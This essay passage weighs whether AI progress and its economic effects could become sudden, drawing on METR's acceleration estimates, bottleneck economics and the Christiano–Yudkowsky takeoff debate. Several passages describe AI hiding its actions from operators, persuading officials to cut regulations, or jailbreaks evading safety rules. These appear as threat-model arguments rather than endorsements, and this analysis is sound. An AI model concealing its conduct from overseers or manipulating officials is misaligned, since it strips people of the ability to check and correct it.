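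Limited computing power is the main difficulty in using such estimates. Laboratories added chips and staff at the same time, so the records don't show what extra thinking would achieve with a fixed number of chips. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate to allow for this, but the right size for that adjustment is hard to know. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. In one version of their model it largely could, but in a version that assumed experiments must grow along with the largest models, it could not. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a very large model.

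Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) that shortages of memory chips were limiting how fast AI could scale, and that something else would probably be the limit later.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

The evidence from inside the laboratories is newer and more direct, though it comes from research that people still lead. In an eleven-week investigation, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Scores on Anthropic's main capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute had not caused this. It attributed perhaps 80%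 of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which may be where AI improves fastest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it.

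Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect: in informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight, with good reason. In its own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) could not get a reliable update in February, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, but it thought the tools were probably helping more than before. Even if the 12-fold figure were right, the company would move only 1.9 times as fast if AI sped up about half of its work by that much and left the rest unchanged.

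OpenAI's figures show the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents working alone could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that people came up with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models. OpenAI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, a much smaller difference than at Anthropic, although the periods and the versions of the index differ.

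New ideas may be the slow step in AI self-improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The result is early and based on one method, but it concerns the kind of work an intelligence explosion would need most. If AI helps with everything except the ideas, they will limit the pace of the whole process.

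None of these measurements gives a value for m. A pace that has doubled once could reflect the one-time gain from a very useful new tool that Hanson described, which would fade as the problems got harder. It could also be the start of a self-improvement loop, and the two would look alike for a year or so. Two of METR's findings slightly favour the loop. AI's share of the acceleration had grown over time, and METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

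In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. He also notes that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their surprise is a reason to take the measurement seriously, since they were not looking for an acceleration. But extrapolating from one doubling assumes that m is above 1, which the measurement cannot show.

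### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind has described its own progress in seemingly conflicting ways. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported, the company found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Mathur (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis in August, told the Financial Times at the end of November that recursive self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models' abilities.

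Much of the conflict disappears once the term is read as he meant it, as AI that helps people develop the next models under human oversight, not machines that redesign themselves. AI can be a major cause of progress without making progress any faster. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace, as chip engineers needed better computers to keep up with Moore's law. Hanson would have predicted both a steady index and a large contribution from AI.

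Part of the conflict remains. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also credited self-improvement with the faster pace of development, whereas in October the company had not found a faster pace. Development may have sped up in between, since Google released two more Gemini 4 models after the October report, but this is weak evidence because a company can release smaller improvements more often. The setting may also matter, because a chief executive telling a newspaper that his company has caught up with its rivals has less reason to be cautious than staff reporting a measurement.

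The October account deserves more weight for the period it covers because it uses an index and a count of code changes, while the interview gave no figures. Google could largely settle the question by publishing the same index with the later models included. If those models fall on the old trend line, AI's help has so far only offset the growing difficulty of the work. If they fall well above it, and the extra computing power doesn't explain the gap, Google would be seeing what METR saw at Anthropic.

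## Whether faster machine intelligence would change the world quickly

Google's index measures what AI models can do, but Vinge also predicted how quickly the world would change. He expected the human era to be over "a month or two" after the first superhuman intelligence. Someone can accept that machines will become far more intelligent than people, even abruptly, and still think factories, hospitals and governments would take decades to change.

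### A Surge instead of a Singularity

In 1998, Max More doubted that superintelligence, even if it came, would change everything within hours, days or weeks. He thought the idea of such rapid change came more easily to computer scientists than to economists.

More argued that to change the world, a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would mostly have to work at the pace of these slower organisations, because they would still dominate the economy. Turning its ideas into physical objects would also take time, unless advanced robots and nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) already existed when it arrived. Once it was part of the economy, it would speed up everything around it a little. He concluded that even if superintelligence appeared abruptly, its effects would be continuous, and he predicted "a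 Surge, not a Singularity".

More's evidence was business computers. Companies had used them for decades, but productivity had begun to improve visibly only in the few years before he wrote, as managers redesigned their processes around the machines. The example is good, but a superintelligence, unlike the computers of 1998, could help with the redesign by advising managers, or could start a competing company with no old processes to replace.

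More also thought that one superintelligence, or a few, would make little difference. But software is easy to copy, so the number would stay small only while chips were scarce. He accepted that millions of very fast minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", though he still did not count these as a break.

### Thought without experiments

Kevin Kelly focused on the experiments. In *Thinkism* (2008), published on The Technium, he imagines that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and asks what happens the next day. His answer is "not much". He was responding to an essay in which such an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and soon works out how to design proteins. It emails orders to laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers the parts of a tiny machine that can build better machines.

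Kelly calls the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". Nobody can find out how cells age by reading everything published and thinking hard, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but someone has to check them against the real system, and that check can go only as fast as the system does.

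Protein folding has since provided a test of Kelly's claim that computation would need experiments. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, which could take months or years for a single protein. Computation had replaced a great deal of laboratory work, but AlphaFold had learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over about fifty years.

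A better thinker can also succeed with fewer experiments. Suppose a cure takes ten rounds of experiments, each lasting two years, with a year of thought before each round. The work takes 30 years. If the thinking becomes instantaneous, the work still takes 20. If the researchers also choose their experiments so well that they need only three rounds, it takes six. Kelly allows for faster thinking but says little about the larger gain from better choices. Even with both gains, the cure in this example takes much longer than a month or two.

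Some work needs hardly any experiments. AI used reasoning and computation to produce its mathematical results of 2026 and to find weaknesses in current cryptography. Government agencies soon urged a change of standards in response to those weaknesses. Kelly's argument is strong for medicine but weak for software, and far more of the world depends on software now than in 2008.

### Slow steps and weak links

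If a share p of some work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speedup.

| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

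If machines do 90% of the work a hundred times as fast and the rest stays at its old speed, the work as a whole goes 9.2 times as fast. Making the machines infinitely fast would raise that only to 10. If machines do 99% of the work, the limit is 100, enough to fit a century of work into a year. Anyone who relies on bottlenecks to prevent a crisis therefore has to say how much of the work will stay slow.

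Economists have a related idea called Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts towards work whose productivity has not improved. Playing a string quartet still takes four people and as many minutes as in Mozart's day, while most manufactured goods have become much cheaper. American farms, by contrast, became so productive that agriculture is now only about 1% of the economy, and making them even more productive would add little to the total.

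Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this to AI. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes their work, AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas and cause a growth singularity, but the sectors hardest to improve keep growth bounded.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a singularity in economic statistics. He reasoned that it depends on whether computing can substitute for ordinary inputs such as labour. If it can, the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital should climb towards 100%, and productivity growth should accelerate. Most of his tests showed no sign of an approaching singularity, and those that did suggested it was about a century away or more. He first published the results in 2015, so his data predate the current AI boom.

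Charles Jones has since worked out the effect of bottlenecks in more detail. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a chain of tasks, each of them essential, so that the scarcest task limits total output. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

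(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the formula gives tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%, as in the last column of the table. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which gives only 2.7-fold at 90% and 7.2-fold at 99%. A σ of 0.75 gives a thousandfold at 90%. If σ is 1 or more, no task is essential, and perfecting any one of them makes output infinite.

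Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that work people could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of GDP. Infinitely productive machines doing all of that work would raise output by half when σ is 0.5, and by less than a fifth when it is 0.3.

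These figures seem surprisingly low, partly because the calculation holds everything else constant. Many people who lost desk jobs would move into the remaining tasks, and the machines would invent better tools for those tasks. The formula describes the first effect of automation better than it describes the economy twenty years later.

Jones and Tonetti's full model includes some of the later effects, because automation in the model produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth in income per person rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

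The historical half of their work rests on a rather shaky measurement. They asked ChatGPT's research tool what share of tasks had been automated in each period, an approach they call "heroic". Their estimates imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

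Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that AI will likely be "the most transformative technology of the modern era". But he expects its effect on growth to be modest in the medium term, even if AI's abilities keep growing very rapidly.

### If machines take over the last tasks

The results depend on whether any tasks are left for people. Jones and Tonetti suggest that machines might never be able to help a patient with dementia through a confused night, or run a kindergarten class. If such tasks make up 5% of the total and σ is 0.3, perfect automation of the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which the model sets at 0.5% a year. If machines eventually take over every task, growth keeps accelerating, and in the version based on the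 computer industry, income becomes infinite by about 2060.

In an intermediate case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and whether growth explodes depends on the details. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes another model in which a growth singularity is possible despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

Checking the machines' work might be the last human task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, will prevent a singularity. This bottleneck is less secure than a shortage of factories because people can choose to remove it. A company that stops checking gets ahead of its rivals until something goes wrong. In mathematics, computers already do some of the checking by verifying formal proofs.

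Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups disagree largely because economists see weak links as serious constraints. Bayesian Investor wrote *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) in response to a talk by Jones that he found mostly sensible, but he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Past growth rates can't settle their disagreement about timing, because it depends on when machines will learn to do tasks that only people have done.

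Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. Making an economy much richer requires improving nearly every link, while an attacker only has to break one, for example by using an AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known recent case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still have large effects. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades.

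Their argument separates invention, product development and adoption. In AI as Normal Technology's July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users experiment, and organisations, professions and laws adapt. He claims that the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

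Electric power is his main example. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with electric power and gained little. The real benefit came from putting power wherever it was needed and rearranging the factory around the flow of work. That took about forty years and required new ways of training and hiring workers.

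Programming shows how a bottleneck can limit the effect of a large improvement. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. Engineers also have to find out what customers need, and understand the finished product well enough to take responsibility for it. By Amdahl's law, making a third of the job instantaneous makes the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. He also reports that over about two years, the accuracy of AI agents rose sharply while their reliability, which includes doing a task correctly every time, improved by only five or ten percentage points.

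Narayanan and Kapoor argue that releasing a product to millions of people doesn't mean those people have adopted it. In a 2025 guide to their essay, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. A new breakthrough wouldn't change their minds, since they expect even rapidly improving models to have slow effects.

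In a footnote to the guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely. In July 2026 Narayanan put this condition at the front of his argument, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. This is a large exception, because Good and Vinge were describing exactly that possibility.

Narayanan still doubts that self-improvement would transform the world at once. He argues that a system could design its own successor without being as creative as humans, and could be that creative without being able to cure diseases. New treatments need clinical trials, which may involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. The system could not avoid these trials by improving its own design, although a government could shorten them.

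### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month, describes AI companies automating their own research and soon producing superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the same authors, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that their essay looks at the most cautious users of AI, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace.

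The original essay used hospitals as an example of caution. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases in practice, and most systems that predict people's behaviour still use decades-old statistical methods. The reply says that doctors went around their institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

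Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical evidence differently. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The figures are so far apart that they must depend heavily on which doctors were surveyed and what counted as a clinical decision. Neither figure measures how often the AI changed a patient's treatment.

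The reply's better argument is that only a few organisations need to adopt AI quickly. AI companies are lightly regulated, very good at using AI, and already use their latest models in their own research. If they reach superintelligence that way, it could help them overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut regulations. The reply also predicts that politicians and armed forces will adopt AI early.

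The two sides are partly talking about different things. A new drug reaches patients only after every necessary step is complete, so the slowest step limits how soon it arrives. In a race between companies or armies, the fastest competitor matters most because the others may have to follow or lose. National output depends largely on processes like drug development, while military power and cyberattacks may depend on races. Power could therefore change hands very quickly even if GDP grows slowly.

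Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with *AI 2027* about whether the need for real-world experience limits how fast AI can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaZero taught itself to play chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand their tests on real roads only gradually. *AI 2027* answers that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It attributes the difference to how much data current AI needs, and sees no reason why future systems could not learn from less.

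Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces this dispute to an assumption implied by the original essay, that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely adopted the previous one. But if AI can become superhuman at programming inside a laboratory, it may acquire general skills that let it learn other work with little feedback. Several generations of AI could then pass before most organisations had adapted to the first.

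### Infrastructure of their own

Some people expected the rest of the world to hold superhuman minds back. One of Vinge's answers in 1998, which he gave to Benford, was that such minds would soon have their own infrastructure.

This answer partly avoids the weak-link argument. An economy that includes human tasks can grow only as fast as those tasks allow. But a smaller economy of mines, power stations, chip factories and robots, in which machines did all the work, could grow quickly even if hospitals and law courts elsewhere changed as slowly as ever. The singularity thesis therefore doesn't require machines to take over every human task.

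But somebody has to build the first factories. Until the machines can make all their own parts, they need human suppliers, permits and power companies, the dependencies More described. Even after that, the time it takes to build factories and refine ore still limits them. Vinge gave no estimate for this period, which could be far longer than his "month or two" unless the machines found much faster ways of making things.

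His second answer was that "throw-away" infrastructure would soon replace even very expensive old systems. In the past, he noted, regions with obsolete infrastructure had been reluctant to scrap it, so regions that started late could sometimes overtake them. He doubted this would matter much over the following thirty years, because "instant" infrastructure would be easy for everyone to adopt. He granted that the owners of the old systems might see their replacement as "an enormous disaster".

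Vinge was right that new software could be installed quickly. ChatGPT had about 100 million users within two months, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now release a new capability to everyone at once. They think these releases make adoption feel much faster than it is, because people constantly have to decide whether to use something new. Vinge's prediction that people would scrap their old systems has been less accurate. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious disadvantages of not modernising it.

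Although he argued that the transition would be fast, he wrote in his reply to More that a slow one would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for it.

### Social shear

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 discussion, thought economic growth might be the wrong measure of progress. He suggested that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead as fast as they could, others would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. He called this "social shear", after the strain in a material when its layers move at different speeds.

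Hanson answered that there had always been far more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long been one limit on growth. He also questioned whether growth would be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at the pace of the time, he expected the economy to double about every two years. That growth rate, about 41% a year, would be more than ten times the usual rate today but far too slow for a transformation in a month.

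Hanson's first answer explains why growth might stay moderate, but it doesn't remove the strain. Suppose one company always uses the newest technology and a rival is always five years behind. If the technology doubles in power every ten years, the leader's version is 1.4 times as powerful as the rival's. If it doubles every year, the leader's version is 32 times as powerful, even though the rival's delay hasn't changed. The same would be true of countries, or of an AI company and the agency that regulates it.

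Vinge expected something similar within countries. In his reply to Sandberg, he predicted that geography would matter less, but that something like a "third world" might be scattered everywhere, "perhaps even city block by city block". He expected acute social strains.

### Growth, productivity and adoption so far

So far the American economy seems to fit More's account better than Vinge's. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to figures the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published in November. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the previous two years and close to the average since 1947.

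The economist Jason Furman estimated on 9 November 2026 that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom, the gain is about 0.6%. These figures measure the effects of AI spending and the paper wealth it has created, so they would be about the same if the data centres later turned out to be useless. Furman separately calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

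The small share of work hours in which people use AI helps explain why the gains are small. The original *AI as Normal Technology* essay, in a passage the AI 2027 authors quote, reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Labour productivity rose by about 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points as a result, roughly the gain to expect if AI made people a quarter more productive during those hours. These data are more than two years old, and programmers especially have since handed far more of their work to AI. The AI 2027 authors say their own adoption figures are the lowest they will ever be.

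In a year when AI solved several long-standing open problems in mathematics, American workers' productivity grew at about the usual pace. This is good evidence that the economic break has not already happened. It also counts against the idea that superhuman ability at a few difficult tasks is enough to cause one.

Low productivity figures are much weaker evidence about a break still to come, because of what economists call the productivity J-curve. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) explains that a technology with many uses may require large investments in reorganisation before it brings measurable gains, and that official statistics at first miss much of that investment. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth sped up about eight years later and slowed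 again about ten years after that. Supporters of AI can therefore explain low figures for several years, but not indefinitely.

Observers also cannot tell from growth figures whether machines will eventually take over the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate a future like past American business, in which three versions of the economy follow almost the same path for 75 years. An economist living through the first 50 years could not tell from the growth rate which version she was in. In one version people always keep some tasks, in another their share of the tasks shrinks towards zero, and in the third machines take over everything and growth explodes.

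A separate machine economy would be equally hard to see at first. Suppose one began with 0.01% of national output and doubled every year. In its first year it would add a hundredth of a percentage point to growth, too little to notice in the statistics. After seven years it would account for a little over 1% of output and add about 1.3 points a year, which economists might mistake for an ordinary boom. It would match the rest of the economy in size about six and a half years after that.

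## The reply that gradual change can still be a crisis

A machine economy like that one would grow without a jump, in a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If it doubled every four months instead of every year, it would grow from about 1% of output to half in a little over two years.

This reply is the strongest answer to both objections. Even if a critic shows that a growth curve has no special point and that people will react to a forecast, people may still react too slowly. The reply relies on only one of the three senses of "sudden", the one about response time.

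### Rules that arrive late

Suppose that some ability of AI systems doubles steadily every four months, and that a legislature passes a rule that takes effect 18 months later. By then the ability will have doubled four and a half times, to about 23 times the level the rule was written for. If the legislature then spends another 18 months amending the rule, the ability will have reached about 500 times that original level by the time the amended rule takes effect, without ever departing from its trend.

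The objector's best response is that a steady trend lets people plan ahead. Legislators who know the doubling time can write the rule for something 23 times larger. But they have to know it fairly accurately. If they think it is six months when it is really four, they will prepare for only an eightfold increase. They also have to persuade others to accept precautions against something that doesn't exist yet. British ministers found this hard in March 2020, even with infections doubling every few days.

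The 23-fold increase also means little without knowing what has increased. If the danger grows only with the logarithm of the measured ability, as in Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", each doubling of ability adds the same amount of danger. There are about four and a half doublings in 18 months, and a legislature might cope with that. But if the danger begins at a threshold, the rule may come too late even after a small increase in ability.

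### Hard and soft takeoff

A "takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability. A hard takeoff is abrupt, and a soft one is gradual. AI Impacts lists Bostrom's ranges from *Superintelligence*: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Many moderate takeoffs would be too fast for a government that needs five years to respond.

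CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes the speed of a takeoff from its continuity, since a fast takeoff can still follow a smooth curve. It uses jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, to show why speed matters. Developers now find jailbreaks after release and fix them in the next version. In a fast takeoff, they might have to find all of them before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify before a fix was ready.

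Vinge expected a very fast transition because machines would think so much faster than people, and this reason doesn't depend on the shape of any curve. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human one does 83 years of thinking in a month, which makes his "month or two" easier to understand, though experiments and other bottlenecks would not speed up with the thinking. Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, and wrote that in one, working out in advance what superhuman minds might be like would be "a matter of life and death". He also mentioned the roboticist Hans Moravec's scenario of a soft takeoff in which ordinary humans keep the Earth and there is ruthless competition everywhere else.

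Yudkowsky's comment for the same 1998 symposium described a slow phase followed by a fast one. The slow phase, which he called "Horizon", begins when a person or machine first exceeds human ability in at least one area. Progress speeds up, societies come under strain, and new weapons make nuclear war look sane by comparison. This could last a generation. Then someone writes an AI that can improve itself, usually within a year of starting, and the fast phase may take a fraction of a second.

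The two men disagreed about which speed was more dangerous. Vinge feared a hard takeoff during an arms race. Yudkowsky, who then wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, thought a civilisation might destroy itself during the gradual phase, and that reaching AI quickly would avoid that risk. He was therefore already describing a crisis that lasts for decades without a sudden takeoff.

### Hanson's growth modes

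Robin Hanson's argument for very fast growth does not require a superintelligent machine. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had doubted that a single invention could cause such growth. He argued that investors start with the best projects, so a technology can raise growth dramatically only if it makes even the worst project they undertake much more productive. It would have to improve almost every kind of capital at once. No technology so far had done so, and he thought all of them combined might take another century and a half to do it.

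Ten years later, in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he proposed a candidate, machines that could replace human workers. He pointed out that about two-thirds of all income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so such machines would affect everything. He also described the history of economic growth as a few long eras, each with its own steady doubling time.

| Era | Doubling time | Doublings in the era | Speed-up over the previous era |
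|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 | about 60 times |

Hanson wrote that if a third transition sped up growth by a similar factor, the world economy would double within a week to a month. His arithmetic seems off, because 15 years divided by 250 is three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. In either range, the economy would change too fast for any legislature to keep up.

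Each earlier transition took less time than the old economy had needed to double. Hanson calculated that if the next were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal fluctuations. Two years after that, it might have grown a millionfold. A government that began responding at the first clear sign and needed five years to do so might not be ready until that growth had already happened.

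His mechanism requires only machines that do most mental work about as well as people. Firms could make such workers much faster than parents can raise children, and each would cost less as computers got cheaper. He expected the machines to be copies of human brains, which now looks less likely than it did in 2008, but the economic argument would apply to any machine that could do the same jobs.

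Two earlier transitions are very little evidence for a third, and Garfinkel considers figures like those for hunters and farmers close to guesswork. Still, Hanson's history counts against a natural argument for gradualism. Hanson himself thought the world economy should improve more smoothly than anything else people have made, because it has more interacting parts. It did improve smoothly within each era, but its growth rate still changed abruptly, by economic standards, at least twice.

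Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these questions on a blog in 2008. On abruptness, they disagreed mainly about where the fast growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought one AI could rewrite itself and pass everyone else in weeks or hours. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together, because firms trade and copy improvements, and he thought it unlikely that a single machine would get far enough ahead to take over. In Hanson's version, no secret project leaves the rest of the world behind, but people still have to live with an economy that doubles every few weeks. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Paul Christiano later took over Hanson's side of the argument.

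### A slow takeoff by Christiano's definition

In 2018 Christiano proposed a testable definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. So "slow" here means growth nearly four times as fast as in the boom of 1950 to 1973, followed by even faster growth.

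Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect. Very powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed, probably some years earlier, so he thinks a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner. He has put the probability of a slow takeoff at about 70%.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI does the same work as people and its output triples every year. The table follows that example and leaves out ordinary growth by holding human output at 100.

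| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 1 and year 5, and ordinary growth of half a percent a year would complete the doubling, so this counts as a slow takeoff. AI's output grows exponentially at a constant rate throughout. But an economist would see nothing unusual in year 2. The first remarkable growth figure appears in year 3, and three years later the economy doubles within a year.

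### Yudkowsky's objection

In a long online discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky goes through Christiano's essay line by line. He first rejects the word "sooner". People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so the takeoff's effects may also come later by calendar date. They come early only relative to superintelligence, whose date is in dispute. Yudkowsky seems to be right, although Christiano's claim holds for anyone who keeps the date of superintelligence fixed.

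Yudkowsky's main objection is that people can always find some measure on which a change was smooth after it has happened. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942, they had a pile of uranium and graphite that could almost sustain one. The earlier pile existed, as Christiano's argument requires, but it produced almost no power. Whatever happens with AI, Yudkowsky says, someone will be able to point to the earlier systems that led up to it.

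So he accepts that there will be a slightly worse AI but denies that it must have almost the same effect as its successor. One reason is that a program may contain nearly all the ideas of its successor and still perform much worse. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, added only a little to earlier methods, yet it played far above the trend for Go programs.

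Another reason is that the world contains thresholds. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to behave, because they would catch it, but an AI that can hide everything does not. Similarly, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if most of the delay comes from approval and manufacture. Yudkowsky therefore expects weaker systems to leave few traces in economic statistics, and in his main scenario "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead".

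Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what the difference between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, but chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will select AI systems for it at every stage, so their usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain still produced an animal that could do a huge range of new things, so AI researchers may come across a similar change.

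Christiano's reply explains why the comparison is weak, but it doesn't show that no such change exists. The problem with Yudkowsky's view is that if growth stays normal until the last moment, normal growth isn't evidence for or against it, and there would be no economic warning before the disaster. Christiano at least named a measure in advance, which matters because a forecaster who chooses the measure afterwards can find a jump as easily as a smooth curve.

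Whether the atomic bomb looks like a gradual advance depends on the measure used. A participant in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a LessWrong discussion, complains that people have made it look gradual by measuring explosive power per dollar, since early atomic bombs were comparable to conventional ones on that measure. Per unit of weight, nuclear fuel holds about a million times as much energy as chemical explosives. That difference mattered more to the people of Hiroshima, because it allowed one aircraft to carry enough explosive power to destroy a city.

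### How often technology has jumped

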